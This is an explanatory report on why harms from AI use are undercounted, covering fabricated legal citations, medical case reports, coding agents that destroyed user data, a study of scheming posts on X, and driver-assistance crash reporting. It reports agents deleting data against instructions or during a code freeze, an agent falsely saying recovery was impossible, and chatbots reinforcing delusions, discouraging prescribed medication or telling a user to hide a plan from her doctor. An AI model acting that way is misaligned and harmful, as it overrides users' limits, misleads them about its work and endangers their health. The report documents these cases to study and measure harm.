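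If a judge only gives a warning, the opponent and the court may well lose more than the user does. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a federal judge in New York found five nonexistent cases in a motion and had to research lawyers' misconduct with AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". Many of the database's entries are therefore better classified as third-party harm, even though a user's mistake caused the harm.

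The clearest self-inflicted cases involve people without lawyers, because the user and the client are the same person. In May 2025 one such litigant, Ehrlich, asked an Israeli court to order Israel's National Academy of Sciences to let him speak at a conference about AI and its dangers. He told the court that he had used AI and asked it to treat any technical error as an honest mistake. The judge refused, because anyone who cites a precedent must check that it exists. The court dismissed his request to speak and ordered him to pay 500 shekels.

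Even here, the AI system did not clearly cause the whole loss. The judge dismissed the request on its merits and gave the false citations as an additional reason, so Ehrlich might have lost anyway. The cause is also uncertain in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, which a Maine court decided eight days before the *Mata* ruling. Charlotin records that the court dismissed the complaint of Scott, who had no lawyer, and ordered Scott to pay the other side's legal fees and costs as a sanction. The fees are easier to attribute to the invented citations than the dismissal is, because the claim may have been weak from the start.

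Some lawyers had reason to trust the tool they used. In the California case *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, lawyers pointed out that LexisNexis had marketed its product as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". The court still imposed a financial penalty and referred them to the bar. It was ruling on the lawyers' duties to the court, which are separate from a developer's duties to its users.

### What the court record misses

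A lawyer is fined for an invented citation only if someone catches it. Court records may therefore include a large share of the fines but only a small share of the errors. A lawyer who looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it before filing may lose an hour's work, but that loss won't appear in court records.

Errors can also go unrecorded after filing. Under the federal rule that Castel applied, a lawyer whose opponent seeks sanctions has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. A lawyer who does so may avoid a ruling, and Charlotin's database would then have no ruling to list.

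Published rulings are easy to miss too. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). About 720 of Charlotin's cases came from federal courts and 340 from state courts. Yet *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that the vast majority of all American cases are filed in state courts. Federal filings are easier to search because they are collected in one place. Federal cases also involve more written legal argument, which may explain some of the imbalance too.

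Citations to real cases that do not support the lawyer's point are harder to catch than citations to invented ones. Hicks explains that a free lookup tool can expose a nonexistent case, but only a careful reading can show that a real one has been misused. A weak argument may be even harder to recognise. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up. If the client loses as a result, the judge will probably write only that the other side had the better argument.

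In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that AI errors in court filings now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). If AI systems invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, the recent decline in recorded errors could overstate the decline in harm.

The database also cannot provide a reliable rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, warns that the figure includes only errors someone caught. The denominator also includes cases in which nobody used AI. To estimate the risk of relying on AI, a researcher would need to know how many filings people prepared with it and how many of those contained errors. Lawyer Ex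 Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make American courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would improve the count of sanctions but would not reveal errors that nobody noticed.

Far less is known about mistakes in legal work that no judge reads. UNC Law Library cites tests, published in 2025 by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Newer tools may do better, but there is little reason to expect a tool to be more accurate when its user is writing a contract or a private letter instead of a court filing.

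In court, a party benefits from showing that its opponent cited an invented law, but outside court there may be no one with a reason to expose the error. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her $900 deposit. The chatbot cites a law that does not exist and wrongly tells her that he can, so she writes to tell him she is dropping her claim. The landlord benefits from saying nothing, even if he knows she is wrong.

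A mistake in a contract can stay hidden for years, because people may not read the terms closely until they have a dispute. If a chatbot leaves out a clause that would have let a freelancer charge for late payment, she may accept the delay as part of doing business. A tax return does have an official reader, but that reader may not point out an overpayment, as in the translator's case. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports invented citations in government documents too, but the public can read those documents and look up their references, whereas the only reader of the tenant's letter is the person who keeps the $900.

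## Medical case reports of harm after chatbot advice

Harm from bad medical advice is easier to discover than harm from a bad contract, because an injured user may see a doctor who has a reason to look for the cause. Since 2025, a few case reports, which are doctors' published accounts of single patients, have described people who became ill after relying on a chatbot. A blood test can reveal a poison, but the doctor usually learns about the chatbot only if the patient mentions it.

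### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known example, a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department in Seattle because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of psychiatric illness and at first did not report taking any medicines or supplements.

His blood seemed to contain too much chloride, a component of table salt. The hospital's test can register bromide, a chemically similar substance, as chloride. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors decided the most likely explanation was bromism, or bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis. Bromism was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, but few doctors see it now. Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to escape,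 so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

As he recovered, the patient explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a "personal experiment". After reading in ChatGPT's answers that bromide could replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

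The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride could be replaced with, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

The doctors' test makes the man's account more plausible, but the question they describe asking did not mention food. They thought he had probably read about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. He may have applied a correct answer about chemistry to his diet, or ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as a seasoning. The developer would bear much more responsibility in the second case, but nobody can tell which happened without a record of the conversation.

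In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. This is encouraging, but Illingworth had to reconstruct the question because the man's exact words are unknown.

### From the hospital to the database

The man was in hospital in 2024, but the case report did not appear until 5 August 2025. News outlets covered it within days, including 404 Media in *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. OpenAI did not dispute the man's account in a statement published by FOX 10 Phoenix in *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*. The company pointed to its terms, under which ChatGPT is not intended for treating any health condition and does not replace professional advice. It added that its safety teams were working to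 reduce risks and that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance.

The AI Incident Database then recorded the case as *Incident 1166*. The entry contains five reports, including the journal article, and lists the patient among those harmed. It is dated to the day the article was published, because the article did not give the date of the poisoning. Anyone who counts incidents by year will therefore place a harm from 2024 in 2025.

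The entry describes ChatGPT's role with "reportedly" or "allegedly", but other accounts dropped this caution. FOX 10 Phoenix and a later retelling, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, both stated as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap. The Live Science article also said the doctors had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet, which would make their test much stronger evidence than it was. A researcher who coded the case from these articles would probably record that the chatbot gave dangerous dietary advice, although the doctors could not establish this.

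The case passed all six filters partly because it was so unusual. A blood test detected the poison, the patient recovered well enough to explain what he had done, and his doctors thought other doctors should know. The story was strange enough to pass the remaining filters. Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that AI had drawn attention away from the bromism, which the magazine considered more relevant to psychiatrists. Someone who felt tired for three months after following a chatbot's diet would probably never have become the subject of a case report.

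### A psychosis with a transcript

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the doctors had access to the patient's conversation with the chatbot. A British man in his thirties, with no psychiatric history, took a large amount of psilocybin (the drug in "magic mushrooms") along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

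He gave his doctors a transcript that ran from the aftermath of the drug use to his time in the emergency department. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT told him, "You're not lost in delusion". When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also suggested ways to promote his revelations to the public. Some of its advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but Shah and Morrin judged the conversation as a whole highly supportive of his delusions.

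ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and told them that a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. The doctors then detained him under mental health law, and he agreed to take olanzapine once he was on the ward. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks in hospital and later recovered fully, even though he had stopped taking olanzapine.

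Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. Lack of sleep, gambling debts, stress at work and a bereavement could also have contributed. He stopped using ChatGPT at about the same time as treatment began, so it is impossible to tell from his improvement which change helped.

The bromide report explains the injury well. The man had a very high blood level of a known poison, his symptoms matched it, and they went away after he stopped taking it. But the evidence that ChatGPT led him to the poison is his own recollection, given while he was recovering from psychosis, and a test of ChatGPT using a question that may have differed from his. In the manic patient's case, anyone can read what ChatGPT wrote, but its effect on the illness is unclear. The best-supported claim is only that its advice contributed to his refusing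 olanzapine in the emergency department, and the doctors cannot say whether he would have accepted the drug without ChatGPT, since people in a manic state often see no need for treatment.

The transcript doesn't show the patient asking for flattery, but Shah and Morrin point out that he could have done so in another chat they had not seen. He later tried the same prompt in a different language model, possibly another company's, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. He said he had come to trust AI because he had used it reliably at home and at work for years. His reliance was reasonable at first but became dangerous when he could no longer judge the answers.

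Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a medical professional who developed psychosis for the first time and believed she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, cite a review that found 26 apparent cases of psychosis among heavy chatbot users. They warn that such a collection cannot establish how common these cases are or whether chatbots caused them. News coverage can make cases seem more numerous than they are. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found 71 articles that described only 36 different cases.

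### Treatment that came late or stopped

A chatbot can also harm its user by making a doctor seem unnecessary. Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old father in Ireland, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat, and its answers described cancer as unlikely. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), he put off seeing a doctor and months later learned he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. The OECD entry's summary is AI-generated.

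The harm in a case like this is hard to measure. Nobody knows when Tierney would have seen a doctor if he had not used ChatGPT, since people often ignore a sore throat, or how far the cancer had already spread by then. Unlike a poison, which can be measured, a delay leaves a disease that the patient would have had anyway, possibly at the same stage.

Lawsuits may uncover evidence that case reports lack. The July 2026 CBS News article *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The man, a pastor, alleges that he delayed seeking care as his symptoms worsened and followed ChatGPT's advice to remain largely immobile. He then developed a blood clot in his lungs, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations.

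A suit filed in California on 27 October 2026 concerns a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle who had lived with epilepsy for about 17 years. The Chinese magazine 新周刊 reports in *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026) that she had lost her job at Amazon and feared that her medication was affecting her thinking and speech before job interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for reducing the medication and kept reassuring her when she described worrying symptoms. The Israeli journalist גואטה (2026) reports in *אל תספרי לרופא* a further allegation that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue despite seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

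The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found her medication at about a fifth of the lowest effective level. So far, the account of what ChatGPT wrote comes from one side of a lawsuit. If her conversations support the allegations, this case will have both a record of the advice and a measurement of her medication level, a combination missing from the bromide report and from Shah and Morrin's. Some doubt about the cause would remain, because people with epilepsy can die suddenly even when they take their medicine.

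Many delays in treatment probably never reach a court or a journal. One case is publicly known only because Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, happened to mention it to an interviewer. An AI system had advised a patient to try ivermectin, a drug for parasites, for testicular cancer. Wachter thought the drug itself would probably do no harm, but that going without proper treatment for a treatable cancer would (WYSU, 2026).

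Tests suggest that a chatbot could cause such delays without making up facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 scenarios, and the researchers varied details such as whether friends or family played down the symptoms. In 52 per cent of the emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, but it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. The test involved no real patients, so it doesn't show how many people have waited too long for care.

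### What hospitals and poison centres can count

A case report can show that a harm occurred and suggest how, but it can't show how often such harms occur, because doctors publish cases that are unusual or instructive. For the same reason, the number of reports is a poor guide to changes over time. A second bromide poisoning would be less novel than the first, so journals might publish fewer reports even if more people were poisoning themselves.

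Searching the records of every patient in a hospital system can find cases that nobody thought interesting enough to publish. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 people who had used one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that those of 38 patients were compatible with harm from using a chatbot. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their condition or easing loneliness.

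The 38 patients make up 0.07 per cent of everyone whose records were searched and 30 per cent of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither figure measures the risk of using a chatbot, because the larger group includes people who never used one and the smaller group includes only those whose use came up and seemed worth recording. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues note that patients rarely tell their clinicians about it, and in one American survey 63 per cent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

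Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls the 38 cases in Aarhus University's *New research* "the tip of the iceberg". This is a reasonable guess, given how the cases were found, but the study did not measure how many others went unrecorded. Some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Østergaard acknowledges that the study does not prove chatbots caused the harm, and that mentions of chatbots probably increased partly because staff became more aware of them.

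Privacy rules also keep these cases out of public databases. The researchers could not describe individual patients' symptoms because someone might identify the patients. An AIID entry requires a specific event, so an editor would have little to enter for any of the 38 cases, even though a doctor had recorded each one.

People call poison centres soon after swallowing something harmful, but the centres' published total does not show how many callers had acted on a chatbot's answer. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* gives a total of 2,092,689 human exposures for the 55 American centres. If one in ten thousand of these had followed chatbot advice, there would have been about 209 such cases in the year, too few to visibly change the total. To count them, staff would have to ask callers where they got their advice and record the answer in a standard way.

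The evidence from this field is mostly anecdotal. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a man in Japan who ate foraged mushrooms after AI told him they were edible, and a 19-year-old in California who died after combining kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a case of good advice, in which an AI platform told the woman to call poison control. Such advice may prevent many injuries, but prevented injuries are rarely recorded.

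### A comparison with drug safety

Doctors have long known that they report only a small share of the harm that medicines cause. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the reactions that researchers found through intensive searching with those reported to an official system. The median share that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent.

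At the median, only about one in 17 drug reactions is reported. There is little reason to think that multiplying the known AI cases by 17 would give the right total. Doctors have a form for reporting drug reactions and an agency to send it to, and the patient's notes usually name the drug and the dose. A chatbot's advice leaves no prescription, and the patient may never mention it. For ordinary harms from such advice, the unreported share could therefore be well above the 94 per cent found for drug reactions.

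The unreported share could be lower for dramatic harms. A bizarre poisoning attracts journalists, unlike a rash from an antibiotic, and a death may lead to a lawsuit. Drug reporting also varies with severity. In the general-practice studies that allowed a comparison, the median unreported share was 95 per cent for all reactions but 80 per cent for serious ones. A single multiplier would hide such differences, which matter a great deal when the known AI cases are mostly severe.

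A chatbot also varies more than a drug does. The same model can answer two users differently, and developers replace their models every few months, so any measured rate of harm would soon be out of date. The rate would also depend on what users did with the answers, because advice causes injury only when somebody acts on it.

Above all, nobody has searched for AI harms as intensively as researchers searched for drug harms to produce the drug figure. The Danish study comes closest, but its researchers could find only what staff had happened to write down. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which clinicians would report suspected cases and patients could agree to donate their transcripts. Researchers would then link the conversations to hospital admissions, changes in medication and episodes of self-harm. The bromide and mania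 reports each lacked one of these two kinds of evidence. Calculating a rate would still require a denominator, and OpenAI says over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

Even an accurate figure for harm to users would not show whether self-inflicted harm is underrepresented compared with harm to others, because that also depends on how much harm to others goes unreported.

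## Users' own accounts of data destroyed by AI agents

Most of what the public knows about files lost to AI agents comes from users who chose to post about their losses, because these users have no opponent who gains by exposing the mistake and no doctor who looks for the cause.

### How an agent comes to delete files

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. It can edit files, run tests or change a database, then use the result to choose its next command. If the user has granted full access, the agent can delete almost anything the user can, often without asking first. The main protections are a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders, and a review step, in which a person or another program checks risky commands.

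A very small error can destroy a user's data. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that stores the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real personal folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review.

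When an AI agent destroys a user's data, the evidence is on the user's machine and perhaps in the developer's logs, where outsiders cannot see it. Even the developer may not recognise the loss, because a command to delete a folder looks much the same whether or not the user wanted to keep the folder.

### Jason Lemkin's database

The best-known account comes from Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he tried Replit, a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in plain language and an AI agent builds it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. After a week he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and he had spent more than $800 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

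Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he instructed that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin mentioned the same eleven warnings in a video that also covered 4,000 fictional people the agent had created, which was a different problem, so it is unclear which instruction he repeated so often. The freeze was only a request typed into a chat, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce it.

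On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent had run destructive commands after some database queries returned empty results. It could reach the live data because Replit used the same database for testing and for the finished app. In its account, SaaStr considered whether it was at fault and explained that nobody there had imagined such an arrangement. An experienced programmer might have checked, but Replit was promoting its product to people with no coding skills and calling it the safest place for vibe coding.

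When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a confession that news outlets quoted widely. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* includes the line "I panicked instead of thinking." At Lemkin's request, the agent also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. These replies are good evidence that the deletion happened, but they don't reliably show why, because a language model asked to explain a failure generates a plausible explanation that may not match the cause. The confession also mentioned "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days.

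The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because every version was gone. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation. Lemkin had briefly relied on the agent to tell him what he had lost, and if he had accepted its answer, he might have made a temporary loss permanent. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

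The lasting harm seems to have been modest. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin described the project as a demo app containing real data and put his loss at around 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he spent building the app before the deletion. Since he got the data back, it is unclear how much of that time he lost.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a reply on X on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. NDTV reports that he promised a refund and a post-mortem. Replit began separating test databases from live ones, and Masad announced work on a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code. Lemkin welcomed the "mega improvements", though SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The same day, Lemkin had reported that the agent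 broke another freeze within seconds of his complaining about the first. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, developers of new apps must now move database changes into the live version themselves.

Masad's reply also means the case no longer depends on one customer's screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the company as the harmed party in incident 1152, so the database records the user's loss as a harm to the user. It does not record many lawyers' fines this way. Whether Replit owed Lemkin more than a refund is a question of liability law.

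### Posts from 2026

The Codex deletions became news largely through Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI. His post on X saying that GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac went viral, according to *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026). Two software developers, Bruno Lemos and Joey Kudish, also described losses. Kudish had backups. Lemos lost a whole production database, but *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that he had backed it up by hand an hour earlier.

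Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data. The agent made it, ran its tests and then began an unrequested clean-up. Sottiaux's explanation about the HOME setting fits Shumer's loss well but does not obviously fit this one, since a production database is not usually a folder among someone's personal files. A company that investigates a group of complaints may find one real fault and leave others unexplained.

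OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said it had found them in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI was investigating what users had told it, so its count may leave out deletions that nobody reported. Сизов cautions that a few posted complaints, even convincing ones, cannot establish that the model alone was at fault.

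Before any of these posts appeared, OpenAI had warned that GPT-5.6 could be careless with destructive actions. The warning was in the model's system card, a document about its testing published two weeks before release. In one internal case, a user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped what they were running and deleted working files. When the user objected, it acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. The case is public because OpenAI chose to describe it, which shows that users' posts are not the only possible source of such reports.

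A much less prominent user had complained months earlier, on 7 March 2026, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user, who was in Australia and using an older model, GPT-5.4, with full access, found the project folder empty and files missing from the desktop and other folders. The report gives the time, app, model and operating system, so it is in some ways more useful to an investigator than a viral post. The cause may have been different from the one Sottiaux identified in July. The user called it "another confirmed case", so it was apparently not the first complaint of its kind.

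Accounts from users without a large following can also draw press coverage. In September 2026 a developer whom the agent addressed as Craig posted on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 of his files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the deletion took just over 100 seconds. The Ukrainian site InternetUA explains how it happened. Craig had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last involved a test area with 614 folders that were really pointers to his working files. While clearing that area, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 originals, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to remove. It also destroyed the stored history that Craig would have needed to recover the originals.

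Craig's agent immediately told him to stop and read what had happened, whereas Lemkin's agent gave him false information about recovery. Craig's post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and according to an automated summary of the thread, the community harshly criticized him for ignoring basic good practice. Researchers have run experiments on who gets blamed for deleted data, but a thread like this already gives other victims a reason to keep quiet. The post has since disappeared, possibly because it included a photograph of a screen, so readers must now rely largely on secondhand accounts of the case.

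### A systematic search of X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tried to collect such posts systematically instead of waiting for journalists to find them. They were looking for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers do not share, and related behaviour such as disobeying instructions. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

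The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, in a screenshot or transcript, of behaviour that looked more like scheming or disobedience than an ordinary fault. Only 895 posts reached that score, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected. In a trial on 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

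These rules suit a study of scheming but not a count of users' losses. A post that said only "the agent just wiped my drive", without a screenshot, would not have entered the sample. The researchers also told the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. If Sottiaux was right that the HOME deletions were honest mistakes, a model following these instructions should have excluded similar posts, however much the users had lost. The 698 incidents also include some harms to people other than the agents' users, such as an agent's blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

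Some of the cases involve serious losses for users. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Another, Google's Antigravity, was told to clear a cache and erased a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs. For privacy, the researchers removed usernames before reviewing posts, and their descriptions do not identify these users or give their follower counts. The study therefore cannot show how much a user's following affects which losses become known.

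Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their 698 incidents in the AIID and conclude that such databases systematically underrepresent scheming. This supports the view that news-based records miss many problems with agents. It does not show how likely a case of self-inflicted harm is to be recorded, because many of the incidents caused little or no harm and might not have met the AIID's definition even if an editor had seen them.

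### Who posts and who keeps quiet

A first-hand post can contain details that a news summary leaves out, such as the instruction, the command, the agent's reply and the time. But a screenshot can be forged, or can omit an earlier message in which the user gave permission. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard links to shared chats as more reliable because users cannot alter them, though many coding agents run outside the chat services that produce such links. Confirmation by the company is stronger evidence still. The companies involved have confirmed the Replit deletion and, in general terms, the Codex ones, but the public evidence about Craig's files comes mainly from Craig.

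The people who post these accounts are not typical AI users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so a sample from it probably overrepresents coding agents and underrepresents ordinary chatbots and uses of AI in health care, education and government. Less technical users may not realise that anything noteworthy has happened. Lemkin and Shumer also both run businesses that benefit from attention. That does not make their accounts false, but someone with no audience and a boss to answer to would have had much less reason to write one.

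The same bias affects trends. The study's monthly count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More capable agents, more people using them and a greater willingness to post evidence could each explain part of the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but say nobody can tell how much higher without developers' internal records.

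A large share of unreported incidents may have happened at companies. An employee who watches an agent delete a customer database may be unable to post the transcript because it contains confidential material. The employer may fear losing customers, being sued or revealing that it gave an agent too much access. If it has a good backup, it can restore the data and tell nobody. The public may learn little even about a loss too big to hide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after its own coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt an environment, and note that the full details are not public.

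## Reports required by law and what they leave out

Reporting laws can force a company to disclose a loss it would rather keep quiet. The United States has required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and these reports include much that news-based databases miss. Newer laws on AI incidents cover far fewer kinds of harm and would not apply to most of the users described so far.

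### Crashes with driver assistance engaged

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. Part of the order covers Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed at the same time but need the driver's full attention. A driver who stops watching the road is relying on the system more than its reliability warrants.

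Walter Huang, a 38-year-old driver, died in such a crash in California in March 2018, before the order existed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* that Autopilot steered Huang's Tesla into the space between the main lanes and an exit, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour. Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention, and found that Huang's injuries were worse because state agencies had failed to report and repair a damaged crash cushion promptly. Another driver had minor injuries. Huang suffered most of the harm, so it was self-inflicted, even though Tesla and the state contributed to it.

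The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A carmaker must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, but only if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. The company must report within five days of receiving notice, which can be an unverified complaint, lawsuit or news story. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

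The 2025 amendment ended a one-day deadline, most duplicate reports and the requirement to file monthly reports when there was nothing new. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in that form and said it planned to turn it into a regulation. Its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), says the order names 106 companies and estimates that NHTSA will receive about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, in line with the number it has been receiving.

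Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85 per cent of the industry's Level 2 reports. Tesla's monthly count rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Four of the July crashes were fatal. Tesla had confirmed to NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged in all four, but nobody had told the public. Lambert identifies such crashes by matching the times, places and vehicles in Tesla's reports with local news stories.

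A news-based database would have had little reason to include these deaths, because the stories described them as ordinary accidents. Compulsory reporting can therefore get a case past the attribution filter, where someone must recognise that an AI system was involved. But it does not separate self-inflicted harm from harm to others. In one of the July crashes, a Tesla working as a rideshare turned across the path of a motorcycle in Maryland, killing both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla. The driver was the person using the system, so all three deaths were third-party harm. The order requires a report regardless of who is hurt, so the total of 236 includes both crashes like this one and crashes like Huang's.

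### Why better vehicle data means more reports

Carmakers can report only the crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send their makers detailed data almost immediately, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. A maker with better data may therefore report more crashes even if its cars were not in more crashes.

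Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes in a year, but the first learns of 80 per cent from its vehicles' data and the second learns of only 20 per cent, mostly from customers. The first would report 800 crashes and the second 200, so the first would look four times as dangerous. Incident databases have the same problem, except that their coverage depends on journalists' interest rather than vehicle data. Among the second maker's customers, drivers who blame themselves are also still less likely to appear in the record.

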